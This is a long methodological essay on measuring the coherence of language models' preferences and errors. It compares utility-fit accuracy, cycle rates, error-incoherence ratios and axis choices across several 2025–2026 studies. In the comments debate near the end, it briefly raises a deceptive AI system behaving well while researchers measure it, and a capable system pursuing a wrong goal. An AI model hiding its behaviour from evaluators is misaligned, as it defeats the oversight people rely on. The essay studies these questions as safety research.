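A utility function can predict most of a model's choices even if some win probabilities break the rules of random utility. Mazeika and colleagues base their main evidence on such predictions, in a plot titled "Coherent Preferences Emerge With Scale". Its vertical axis shows utility-fit accuracy, which they compute in four steps:

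1. Fit the Thurstonian model to the answers on 8,965 pairs, which gives every outcome a mean and a variance.
2. For each held-out pair, predict that the outcome with the higher mean will win.
3. Turn the 20 observed answers on that pair into a label, according to which side of one half the win rate falls on.
4. Count the share of held-out pairs on which the prediction and the label agree.

Counting choices as right or wrong ignores the size of the predicted probability. Suppose the fitted function gives the horse a 51% chance against the kayak. If the model picks the horse all 20 times, the pair counts as a success. If it picks the horse 9 times, the pair counts as a failure, although the prediction is much closer to the observed 45% than it was to 100% in the first case.

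### One pair under different scores

The table shows the best possible results on a single pair, even for someone who knows its exact win probability. *Log-loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the actual answer, averaged over answers, so lower is better.

| True win probability | Accuracy on single answers | Accuracy on the majority of 20 | Accuracy on the majority of very many | Log-loss on single answers |
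|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.10 |

If each row were a different model, the five models' scores would rise gradually when based on single answers. Scores based on majority labels from very many answers would jump from 0.50 to 1 between the first model and the second, then stay there. Majority labels from twenty answers produce nearly the same jump, although a pair at 0.55 would still get the right label only about 67% of the time.

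Log-loss and the Brier score also change gradually, but both measure more than fit. The prediction is perfect in every row, and the loss falls only because the choices become more decisive. Subtracting the loss of a perfect prediction isolates the fit and leaves zero in all five rows. The same five models can therefore produce a slope, a jump or a flat line, depending on the metric. Mazeika and colleagues report accuracy but not log-loss or the Brier score.

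### From one pair to a whole model

A model's accuracy is an average over many pairs, which softens the jump. Suppose the outcomes' means form a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and every outcome's value wobbles with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best possible accuracy on single answers is then

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{s}{\sigma}\right).$$

| $s/\sigma$ | One answer per pair | Majority of 20 | Majority of very many |
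|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 58% | 73% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 84% | 100% |
| 1 | 75% | 91% | 100% |
| 2 | 85% | 96% | 100% |
| 4 | 92% | 98% | 100% |

With 20 answers per pair, most of the rise happens among indecisive models and the curve then levels off, so the number of answers matters when comparing studies. A forum post called *brief explorations in llm value rankings* reports that Bradley–Terry rankings predict unseen comparisons with 62.4% accuracy for OpenAI's o4-mini and 88.1% for xAI's Grok-4. Each comparison is a question that lets the model express either of two values, such as "copyright respect", and an automatic grader scores how much it expresses each. If each comparison has only one result, these figures belong in the single-answer column, and the gap between 62.4% and GPT-4o's 92.0% is smaller than it looks. The post also gives a margin of error for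 each accuracy, based on repeating the fit on 50 random splits of the data.

Ties lower the ceiling further. Suppose a model always picks the same outcome on four pairs in five, and always answers "A" on the fifth. After averaging over both orders, the fifth pair is an exact tie, and if it gets an arbitrary label, no utility function can predict that label more than half the time. The best possible accuracy is then 90%, and the average confidence is also 90%. GPT-4o's figures are 92.0% and 90.3%, so its utilities may fit about as well as they could. But if its uncertainty followed the bell curves above, the same confidence would allow an accuracy of about 97%, and 92.0% would leave a real gap. (The comparison is rough, since the two figures may come from different pairs.)

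Scores for prediction and strict ordering tend to agree. Across the 16 configurations that Ajayi and colleagues tested, strict monotonicity and AUC correlate at 0.81. Some of this agreement could come from decisiveness, because a configuration that nearly always gives the same answer to the same comparison statement will score well on both.

### Which pairs the models have to answer

Mazeika and colleagues' algorithm starts with 500 random pairs and then adds batches of up to 500. It picks untried pairs that are in both the 10% with the closest fitted means and the 20% with the fewest earlier comparisons, and relaxes these limits if too few pairs qualify. Because the fitted means differ between models, each model gets a different set of questions.

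Testing on such close pairs would lower the scores. A chooser with $s/\sigma=3$ could reach 97% on random pairs with 20 answers each, but only about 73% on the closest tenth. The February 2025 preprint left open whether this happened, but the conference version rules it out because its held-out pairs are random.

Active selection can still affect the quality of the fit. When a model's answers are mostly noise, the early fitted means are too, and the algorithm can't tell which pairs are close. Active selection may therefore help weak models less than strong ones. If the list is short enough, asking about every pair avoids this problem. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) did this with 144 scenarios, which make 10,296 pairs, and asked about each pair ten times.

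Random pairs also have a drawback, because many of them are easy. Suppose a chooser can only sort the 500 outcomes into six equal piles, from terrible to wonderful, and tosses a coin between outcomes in the same pile. Two random outcomes fall into the same pile about one time in six, so this chooser's best accuracy is about 92%, the same as GPT-4o's. Its cycle rate would be under 1%. GPT-4o presumably makes finer distinctions, but 92% accuracy doesn't prove that it does.

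The same ceiling makes newer models hard to tell apart. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models in four domains and found an average accuracy of 94.4% on held-out pairs.

| | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Between models | 93.4% (DeepSeek V3.2) | 95.6% (Qwen3.6 Plus) |
| Between domains | 92.1% (policies) | 98.6% (religions) |

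Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, scored 93.6%, about the same as much larger ones. Scores this high may leave too little room to show a difference, so they aren't good evidence that coherence has stopped rising with size. The choice of domain affected the score about three times as much as the choice of model. In three of the domains, the options were numbers of lives saved, so many pairs probably had an easy answer.

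Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether the fitted utilities motivate the models. They promised to fund either a highly ranked or a low-ranked outcome if a model's essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When they instead urged the model to try hard, its work won 76.8% of the time. A utility function can therefore fit forced choices very well without predicting effort.

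### The scale of the expected-utility error

Mazeika and colleagues also test how models value gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, by adding them to the list of options and fitting a utility to each. According to expected-utility theory, a gamble's utility should equal the probability-weighted average utility of its possible results. The *expected-utility error* is the average absolute difference between the two. It falls as MMLU accuracy rises, with a correlation of −0.874. The correlation is −0.676 for events with no stated probabilities, such as a party winning an election.

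This error has no natural unit. If we multiply every mean and standard deviation by ten, the Thurstonian formula gives the same win probabilities, but the error becomes ten times as large. Comparing models therefore requires a common scale, which the paper doesn't state outright. It says the real utilities lie roughly between −3 and 3, which suggests that the researchers standardised them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

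On that scale, for even gambles between randomly chosen outcomes, a chooser with random utilities would have an error of about 0.98, and one who rated every gamble as exactly average would have an error of 0.56. The vertical axis of the published plot runs from 0.3 to 1.0, so a model could move from near the top to below the middle without learning anything about gambles.

Estimation noise also adds to the error. With 8,965 pairs and 20 answers per pair, each option appears in about 717 answers. Suppose two choosers value gambles exactly as the theory requires, but one is decisive ($s/\sigma=3$) and the other answers almost at random ($s/\sigma=1/7$). Noise in the fitted utilities gives the first an error of about 0.02 and the second an error of about 0.4. Greater decisiveness can therefore lower the error without any change in the attitude to gambles. It probably doesn't explain the whole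 trend, because even the lowest errors in the plot are around 0.3, far more than this noise would produce in a decisive model.

A different scale could even reverse the trend. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fixes $\sigma$ at 1 for every item, so a more decisive model gets more widely spread utilities. Suppose the decisive chooser has a standardised error of 0.3 and the nearly random one an error of 1.0. In units of $\sigma$, the errors become about 0.9 and 0.14, so the decisive chooser looks worse. Standardising the utilities seems better for this question because it measures the error against the differences between outcomes that the chooser cares about. A claim about the size of the error means little unless the researcher names the scale.

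The same study measures estimation noise by drawing 1,000 random resamples of the items, refitting the utilities each time, and recomputing a graded decisiveness score from 0 to 1. It uses the same resamples for every model, so it can also calculate a margin of error for the differences between models. Applying this method to the expected-utility error would show how much of the gap between a weak and a strong model exceeds the noise.

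### Are small models' preferences merely hard to read?

Critics of the preprint proposed another explanation for the whole trend. Small models may already have preferences but express them badly in a forced choice. They may lose track of one option, or react to the label "A" more than to the text after it. These errors would appear as noise in the fitted model, so coherence would seem to grow as models got better at answering the question.

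If the noise is random, more answers should reveal the underlying preferences. A chooser with $s/\sigma=0.25$ could reach 73% accuracy with 20 answers per pair, 89% with 200 and 96% with 2,000. If a small model's accuracy stopped rising well before that, its choices would contain some real inconsistency or a repeated misreading. Mazeika and colleagues found that using more than 20 answers hardly changed the utilities, but they published this check only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the objection concerns much weaker models.

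Defenders of the paper reply that probes worked well only for the largest of three Llama models. Each probe is a linear formula that turns the *hidden state* (the numbers a layer of the network computes from an outcome's text) into a mean and a variance. The defenders argue that if the smallest model had orderly preferences but expressed them badly, a probe should have detected them.

This reply is weaker than it looks because the researchers trained and tested the probes on the same forced choices that the critics distrust. If a small model's answers are mostly noise, even a probe that read its preferences perfectly would predict those answers poorly. The result does support the narrower claim that the small model's choices contained a pattern the probe couldn't recover from the hidden states. This assumes that the model's ordinary fit was well above chance, like the others in the accuracy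 plot.

The critics can also point out that a larger model offers more probes to choose from, but this can't explain a rise in accuracy from near chance to nearly that of the ordinary fit. The published figure for each model is the best test accuracy at any layer, and the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers while the smallest has 16. Picking the best of 80 equally good layers instead of the best of 16 would add only about one percentage point on a test of 1,000 pairs.

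The number of inputs to the probe is a more serious problem. Even the smallest model's hidden state has 2,048 numbers, and there are only 500 outcomes, so a linear formula can in principle learn a separate utility for every outcome. Holding out pairs doesn't prevent this, because the same outcomes appear in other pairs. A high score may show only that the hidden states differ enough to tell the outcomes apart. Many other properties of a text may also become easier to read from the hidden states as models grow. The defenders accept that larger models represent most things better and see no reason for values to be an exception. This is plausible, but it makes the probe result weaker evidence that values in particular emerge with scale.

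*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter design. The researchers trained probes on 4,000 tasks, chose the settings on another 1,000, and tested on 1,000 held-out tasks whose utilities came from a separate round of choices. They also checked how well a separate text encoder could predict the utilities from the task descriptions alone. But they used two fairly large models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B, so the comparison with small models remains to be done.

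## Scores that divide one kind of error by total error

None of the scores so far depends on whether a model's choices are right. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used tasks with a known target and measured the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency. On hard questions this share tended to rise with model size, so larger models looked less coherent. Mazeika and colleagues and Wang and colleagues had found that larger models had more coherent preferences. Much of the apparent conflict comes from dividing inconsistency by total error.

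### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Suppose a model answers the same exam question 30 times. If it picks the same wrong option every time, its error is all *bias*. If it usually picks the right option and occasionally slips, its error is mostly *variance*. Hägele and colleagues split the error on each question into squared bias plus variance, and define *error-incoherence* over a set of questions $q_i$ as

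$$\frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{Error}(q_i)}, \qquad \text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

A value of 0 means that every error is consistent, and a value of 1 means that none is.

Statisticians usually estimate the two parts of the error by training a model many times, but Hägele and colleagues kept the model fixed and repeated each question. For the multiple-choice exams, they drew ten random sets of worked examples for the prompt and collected three answers with each set, so the variance includes the effect of changing the examples.

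The split also requires a measure of error. With the Brier score, squared bias is $\lVert y-\bar f\rVert^2$ and variance is the average of $\lVert \bar f-f\rVert^2$, where $y$ is a list with 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, $f$ is one of the model's answers in the same form, and $\bar f$ is the model's average answer. The study's main results use log-loss and a geometric average instead. Hägele and colleagues report similar trends with both measures.

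### How the ratio can rise while both kinds of error fall

Write $B$ for squared bias and $V$ for variance. The ratio is

$$\frac{V}{B+V}=\frac{1}{1+B/V},$$

so it depends only on the size of $B$ relative to $V$. It rises whenever bias shrinks by a larger factor than variance does.

| Change | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fall, bias faster | 0.30 → 0.05 | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.40 → 0.10 | 0.25 → 0.50 |
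| Both fall, variance faster | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.10 → 0.02 | 0.40 → 0.22 | 0.25 → 0.09 |
| Both rise, bias faster | 0.05 → 0.40 | 0.05 → 0.10 | 0.10 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.20 |
| Both nearly vanish | 0.05 → 0.0001 | 0.05 → 0.0009 | 0.10 → 0.001 | 0.50 → 0.90 |

The incoherence score doubles in the first row even though the variance halves, and it falls by more than half in the third row even though the variance doubles.

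The ratio is undefined when total error is zero and unstable when total error is just above zero. Suppose a model answers 100 questions 30 times each and makes one mistake on each of three questions. Its ratio is close to 1. If the answer key for one other question is wrong, all 30 of the model's correct answers to that question are marked wrong, and the ratio drops to about 0.09. Hägele and colleagues assume that the answer keys contain no mistakes.

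The ratio is still useful for describing what kind of error a model makes when it fails. The distinction matters, for example, because averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers of OpenAI's o4-mini on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. For a model with $B=V=0.05$, averaging 32 answers would cut the ratio from 0.50 to 0.03.

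Such a score does not measure how often a model errs or contradicts itself. In a revised blog post about the study, Hägele and colleagues explain that both bias and variance drop as models grow, and that they care mainly about what errors look like "rather than how frequently they occur".

### Results for model size and reasoning length

To study the effect of model size, the researchers gave 5,700 MMLU questions to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, using that length as a proxy for difficulty. Accuracy was indeed lower on the questions with longer reasoning.

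As the models grew, the ratio fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest group. Hägele and colleagues call the trend on the hardest group noisy. Bias shrank at a similar rate in every group, but variance shrank much more slowly on hard questions. The rise therefore belongs in the first row of the table above, where both kinds of error fall. The result was similar on the hardest GPQA questions. On the hardest MMLU questions, the ratio also rose for Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3.

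A second experiment trained networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate an optimiser moving step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the ratio rose. But these networks ran at temperature 0, and the variance apparently came from the 4,096 different starting points. This variance measures how widely the end points scatter, not whether a network gives conflicting answers to the same question.

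The evidence on reasoning length covers Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3. The ratio rose with average reasoning length on GPQA and on multiple-choice questions about AI safety, and with the number of actions on SWE-bench, where models repair real software and unit tests check the result. Models reason longer about hard questions, so difficulty could explain the rise. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the answers to each GPQA question at the median length. The longer half had a clearly higher ratio, although accuracy was almost the same in both halves.

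This comparison is more convincing than the trend with size. If total error stays the same, the ratio can rise only if variance rises, so the division can't have produced the result. The cause of the extra variance is less certain. The forum post *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short argument can plausibly support fewer of the options than a long one. Longer reasoning would then lead to more varied answers whatever model was answering, so the extra variance would be real but would reflect the questions rather than the models.

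Natural variation in length also differs from a longer reasoning budget. When the researchers raised the budget through the developers' settings, the ratio fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

### Why a model that is usually right can score as incoherent

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, re-analysed the data on model size. In those experiments each answer is a single letter, which amounts to a probability of 1 for one option and 0 for the rest. The logarithm of 0 is infinite, so the original study replaces each 0 with about $10^{-12}$. Graham and colleagues show that the ratio on one question is then approximately

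$$\frac{1-p_m}{1-p_g},$$

where $p_m$ is the share of samples that give the model's most common answer and $p_g$ is the share that give the right one. If the most common answer is right, the two shares are equal and the ratio is about 1, however rarely the model slips.

They illustrate this with invented votes on a question with three options. The last column adds the Brier version, calculated from the definitions above.

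| Votes for the right answer | Votes for the first wrong answer | Votes for the second wrong answer | Ratio with log-loss | Ratio with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 |

The models in the first two rows are equally consistent, since each departs from its usual answer once in nine attempts. The model that is usually right gets a far higher incoherence score under both versions. The Brier score separates the other rows better but doesn't fix this problem. If a model gives the right answer with probability $p$ and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, its error is $2(1-p)$ and its variance is $2p(1-p)$. Variance divided by error is therefore $p$, the model's accuracy on that question.

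Over a set of questions, the log-loss ratio is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. For example, on ten hard questions, a small model might always get five wrong in the same way and answer the other five correctly 60% of the time. A larger model might always get one wrong in that way and answer the other nine correctly 90% of the time. The ratio rises from 0.29 to 0.47, even though the share of answers that differ from the usual one falls from 20% to 9%.

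Graham and colleagues argue that the ratio rises towards 1 as accuracy improves, and that this alone can produce the trend on hard questions. But accuracy also improved on easy questions, where the ratio fell. The ratio rises only if larger models reduce their consistent errors faster than their occasional slips. On easy questions, a few consistent errors, or mistakes in the answer key, may account for most of the remaining error.

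They also scored the same answers in four other ways:

- the entropy of the answers, which is zero if they are all the same and grows as they spread out
- how often two answers to the same question differ
- how often an answer differs from the model's most common one
- how often the model misses a question it usually gets right.

On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four alternative scores were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. The original ratio was higher for the largest model in Qwen3 and Gemma 3, so the direction of the trend in those two families depends only on the choice of score. The four alternatives showed the same pattern on GPQA. However, a model that has learned the answer to an exam question is likely to repeat it, so the fall in these four scores partly reflects better knowledge.

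### The critics and the replies

The fullest criticism is a forum post by RobertM (2026), *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which has a ratio of at least 0.999, and asks why this should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that it would be "a much better position to be in", because any wrong goal the model pursued would be inconsistent across runs.

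Arithmetically, the reassurance comes from the tiny bias, not the ratio. If both kinds of error were a hundred times larger, the ratio would be the same. If the variance disappeared and the bias stayed, the ratio would drop to 0 even though the model would be better.

RobertM also points out that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein agrees, and the formula implies it because such a model has no variance. The same model would look no more coherent than one that chose by coin toss if it were measured by Wang and colleagues' cycle rate.

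They disagree more about size. RobertM says that coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most experiments. Sohl-Dickstein answers that two of the three panels in the paper's summary figure show a robust rise in incoherence. One of these covers the small networks that imitate an optimiser, and the other covers a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. Only the third panel covers language models answering the same question repeatedly, and its result is mixed. Sohl-Dickstein's more cautious conclusion, that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent, fits the data better.

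Some of the dispute was about the word "incoherence", which appears in the abstract that RobertM quotes. The paper now uses "error-incoherence". In another reply, someone on the authors' side proposed "cross-sample error-consistency", which is clumsy but describes the measure well.

A commenter on the same post also objected that the result for harder tasks is trivial, because harder tasks cause more mistakes. But more mistakes raise the ratio only if the extra ones are inconsistent. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its error rises and its ratio falls. In the GPQA data, both parts of the error grew with reasoning length, but variance grew faster, which does not follow from the definition of the ratio.

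The other objection was that randomising is sometimes the best strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a perfect player would be scored as incoherent. This doesn't affect exam questions, which have one right answer, but it matters for preferences. A model that picks the horse half the time and the kayak half the time has made no error, so there is no total error to divide by. For open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues themselves reported only how much the answers varied.

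David Johnston partly defended the paper in the comments. He argued that a highly capable system with the wrong goal should fail consistently, so a high share of variance is some evidence against that danger. RobertM replied that a deceptive system could behave well while researchers are measuring it. The ratio also sums errors across questions, so common errors outweigh rare ones. If a model errs 10% of the time on 999 questions and always fails the remaining one in the same way, its ratio is about 0.99, even if that one failure is dangerous.

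### Why cycles can become rarer while the ratio rises

Both scores can be computed for one simulated chooser if its questions have right answers. Suppose it has to say which city has more people in each pair drawn from three cities. It follows the Bradley–Terry rule from the discussion of cycles, with equal spacing $d$ between cities next to each other in its ranking. The table gives the Brier version of the ratio for a chooser that ranks the cities correctly and for one that ranks them in reverse.

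| Spacing $d$ | Cycle rate | Ratio, correct ranking | Ratio, reversed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.028 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.0045 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.00065 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

As the chooser becomes more decisive, cycles nearly disappear. If its ranking is correct, the few errors left are almost all slips, so the ratio approaches 1. If its ranking is reversed, almost every answer is wrong in a consistent way, so the ratio approaches 0. The cycle rate is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on which answers are right. As a model learns the right answers, we should therefore expect its cycle rate to fall and its error-incoherence to rise.

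Reporting the two parts separately avoids the problem. *Latent Coherence* (2026) does this when testing whether models' probability estimates obey the law of total probability. Under this law, an event's probability must equal the average of its probabilities under each possible condition, weighted by how likely each condition is. The researchers put some questions in three wordings and estimate how much the answers vary with the wording and how much they break the law under every wording. They call the consistent violations "incoherence" and the variation "instability", whereas Hägele and colleagues would count a consistent error as bias, and so as coherent.

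A researcher can also count how often a model contradicts itself. Graham and colleagues asked each model 175 questions, 20 times each, and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort the answers into incompatible positions. The 16 standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4.

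## Logarithmic and linear axes, and the choice of capability measure

The same coherence scores can form trends of different shapes depending on the choice of axes. The vertical axis can show the score itself or a function of it, such as its logarithm. The horizontal axis can show any of several capability measures, each of which spaces the same models differently.

### Five cycle rates, drawn three ways

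One example is the simulated chooser with one fixed ranking, described in the discussion of cycles. The table lists its cycle rates as the spacing between its options grows from 0 to 4.

| Spacing | Cycle rate | Base-10 logarithm | Chance of at least one cycle in 1,000 independent triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | −0.60 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.127 | −0.90 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.028 | −1.55 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.0045 | −2.35 | 99% |
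| 4 | 0.00065 | −3.19 | 48% |

On a linear axis, almost 90% of the fall happens in the first two steps, and the curve then flattens near zero. On a logarithmic axis, where each unit stands for a factor of ten, the curve keeps falling and gets steeper, because the first step halves the rate and the last divides it by about seven.

The linear axis is better for showing how often a user will run into a contradiction. In 1,000 triples, the first step removes 123 cycles and the last removes four. The logarithmic axis is better for judging whether the cause of the improvement is still having an effect, because a constant proportional improvement appears as a straight line. At large spacings $d$, the cycle rate is close to $2e^{-2d}$, so each extra unit of spacing divides it by about 7.4.

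The last column concerns a different risk, *Dutch-booking*, to which Wang and colleagues say unstable preferences could expose a system. Someone uses a cycle to lead the system through a series of trades that each look good but together lose money. If one cycle is enough to do this, the chance that a chooser is exploitable stays near 100% for the first four choosers and halves for the fifth. That would look like sudden emergence, although the spacing grew evenly. The score is again a product, because a chooser is safe only if all 1,000 triples are free of cycles.

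Mazeika and colleagues plot the logarithm of the cycle rate against MMLU accuracy. Suppose the points lay on a straight line from −0.5 (about a third of triples) to −2 (1%). On a linear axis, 85% of the fall in the cycle rate would come in the first half of the accuracy range. The same data could then support either a steady decline in cycles with capability or an early drop followed by little change.

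One figure in Wang and colleagues' study plots the logarithm of the cycle rate next to preference strength on a linear axis. The simulated chooser's results would look inconsistent in such a figure, because its strength rises from 0 to 0.28, 0.41, 0.47 and 0.49, levelling off, while its cycle curve steepens. Most of this contrast comes from the axes. The gap between strength and its maximum of 0.5 shrinks from 0.50 to 0.22, 0.085, 0.032 and 0.012, and the logarithm of this gap drops in nearly equal steps.

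Taking logarithms of cycle rates can change which of two groups of models has the higher average, even though it preserves the order of individual models. Suppose two small models both have a rate of 0.02, and two large ones have rates of 0.001 and 0.05. The large models' average rate is 0.0255, which is worse than the small models' 0.02, but their average base-10 logarithm is −2.15, which is better than the small models' −1.70. Fitting a line also averages the data, so when the data are scattered, even the direction of a trend can depend on the axis.

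### The floor, and models with no cycles

A logarithmic axis makes differences among the most coherent models look large, though these differences are measured worst. The Quora experiment covers 2,400 triples, 120 in each of its 20 groups, so the lowest possible rate above zero is one in 2,400, or about 0.0004, which has a base-10 logarithm of −3.4. The GDPval experiment has 1,680 triples, so its lowest possible rate above zero is about 0.0006.

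On the logarithmic axis, going from one cycle to two moves a point as far as going from 300 to 600. Even one stray answer can add several cycles. If a model ranks ten questions perfectly but once picks the worst over the best, that answer creates eight cycles, one for each question ranked between them.

A model with no observed cycles cannot be plotted on a logarithmic axis, since zero has no logarithm. This can happen by chance: a model with a true rate of 0.00065 would produce 1.6 cycles on average in 2,400 triples, but none about 21% of the time if cycles were independent. The researcher then has to leave the model out, which removes one of the most coherent, or replace the zero with a small number. Half a cycle in 2,400 triples would put the point at −3.7. One in a million would put it at −6, which would make a steady decline appear to end in a sudden drop. Hägele and colleagues used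 about $10^{-12}$ for zero probabilities in their own calculation, which would put the point at −12 here.

Neither study of cycles states a rule for handling zeros. Wang and colleagues report correlations for the logarithm that include all 20 models in both experiments, so either every model produced at least one cycle or they replaced the zeros. The appendix that Mazeika and colleagues cite for the cycle calculation in the conference version of *Utility Engineering* doesn't describe the calculation, so the floor of their plot is also uncertain. If they drew triples only from the 8,965 pairs that each model answered, and those pairs had been chosen at random, there would be about 7,700 complete triples and a floor of about 0.00013.

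Showing the uncertainty would be safer than choosing a substitute for zero. Finding no cycles in 2,400 independent triples is compatible with any true rate up to about 0.00125, so a researcher could draw a bar extending down from that value instead of a point.

### The logit, for scores with a floor and a ceiling

Logarithms stretch the scale near 0 but not near 1. Utility-fit accuracy and strict monotonicity run into a ceiling at 1, and for such scores the usual choice is the *logit*,

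$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is the inverse of the logistic function $\sigma$. It stretches both ends equally. If accuracy rises from 90% to 95% and then to 97.5%, the gain in points halves, but each step also halves the errors. The logits are 2.20, 2.94 and 3.66, so the steps are nearly equal.

The logit is infinite at 0 and 1, so researchers can't use it for Opus 4.6's perfect strict monotonicity on ladders about life and species without adjusting the score. Using the logit also assumes that a score of 1 is reachable. If a model always answers "A" on a fifth of the pairs and those ties get arbitrary labels, its utility-fit accuracy can't exceed 90%, and its logit can't exceed 2.2, however well the utilities fit. There is a similar problem at the bottom of the scale, because guessing on a four-option exam gives 25%. It therefore makes sense to rescale accuracy to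 $(p-0.25)/0.75$ before taking the logit.

The choice between the logit and the natural logarithm hardly matters for cycle rates. When $p$ is small, $1-p$ is close to 1, so the two are almost the same.

### When the capability measure runs out of room

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Suppose five models have underlying abilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, their benchmark accuracy is the logistic function of ability, and their coherence rises by 0.2 with each unit of ability.

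| Ability | Benchmark accuracy | Coherence | Rise in coherence per point of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.1 | – |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.3 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.9 | 0.07 |

Coherence rises in a straight line when plotted against ability, but it curves upwards when plotted against accuracy. The curve is about eight times as steep at the end as at the start, because the first step in ability covers 23 points of accuracy and the last covers only three. A reader could easily mistake this for a sudden rise in coherence among the most capable models.

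Mazeika and colleagues' MMLU axis runs from about 50% to 90%, a range in which saturation compresses capability differences only mildly. In logits, the gap between 80% and 90% is twice as large as the gap between 50% and 60%, or about one and a half times as large after correcting for guessing. Saturation may therefore have steepened the right-hand side of their plots a little, but it is unlikely to have created a jump. Wang and colleagues used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index instead because many of their models had saturated MMLU.

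A capability measure can also hide a jump. In Du and colleagues' experiments, MMLU accuracy stayed at chance until training loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. If coherence took off at the same point, a plot of coherence against MMLU accuracy could be a straight line, because both would have jumped together. Plotting each against training loss would reveal the jump. Mazeika and colleagues' accuracy plots begin well above chance, so they provide little evidence about coherence when accuracy is near chance.

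The same issue arises with model size, which researchers usually plot on a logarithmic axis. If coherence rises by 0.1 with every tenfold increase in parameters, the trend is a straight line on that axis, but on a linear axis it rises steeply among small models and then flattens. Mazeika and colleagues' bar chart of probe accuracy has evenly spaced bars for models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. This amounts to a logarithmic axis, because each model is eight or nine times as large as the one before.

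### One trend against six other measures

To test whether their results depended on the Intelligence Index, Wang and colleagues repeated every correlation with six other measures. Two come from LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and one of these adjusts for answer style. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks. The others are a coding index, the model's release date, and accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a selection of the GPQA science questions. The table shows each measure's Pearson correlation with the logarithm of the cycle rate, with Spearman's in brackets.

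| Measure | Models | Quora questions | GDPval tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena rating | 20 | −0.70 (−0.63) | −0.48 (−0.44) |
| LMArena, adjusted for style | 20 | −0.74 (−0.69) | −0.55 (−0.56) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 16 | −0.79 (−0.76) | −0.63 (−0.69) |
| GPQA Diamond accuracy | 15 | −0.82 (−0.82) | −0.63 (−0.70) |
| Release date | 20 | −0.69 (−0.57) | −0.41 (−0.45) |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Index | 20 | −0.64 (−0.59) | −0.62 (−0.62) |

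All the correlations with cycles are negative, so more capable models tend to have fewer cycles on every capability measure. Wang and colleagues also probably didn't choose the Intelligence Index as their main measure to make the result look stronger, because most of the alternatives give stronger correlations. For cycles on the Quora questions, the index gave a correlation of −0.67, and five of the six alternatives give a stronger one. For preference strength on the same questions, all six give a stronger correlation than the 0.51 they reported.

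The differences between measures mean less. GPQA and the Epoch index have the strongest Quora correlations, but this may be because they lack scores for five and four of the models, respectively. A fair comparison would use the same 15 models for every measure. The estimates are also rough. With 20 models, a correlation of −0.64 is compatible with a true value from about −0.28 to −0.84, a range that includes every correlation in the Quora column. The weakest GDPval correlation, −0.41, is just compatible with no trend.

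These six tests are not independent either. Across the 20 models, the Intelligence Index has a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with both GPQA and the coding index, and its lowest correlation, with the LMArena rating, is 0.75. Measures that rank the models in nearly the same order will mostly give the same results. Every row also uses the same models and answers, so if position bias inflated the GDPval trend for the weakest models, it did so under all seven measures.

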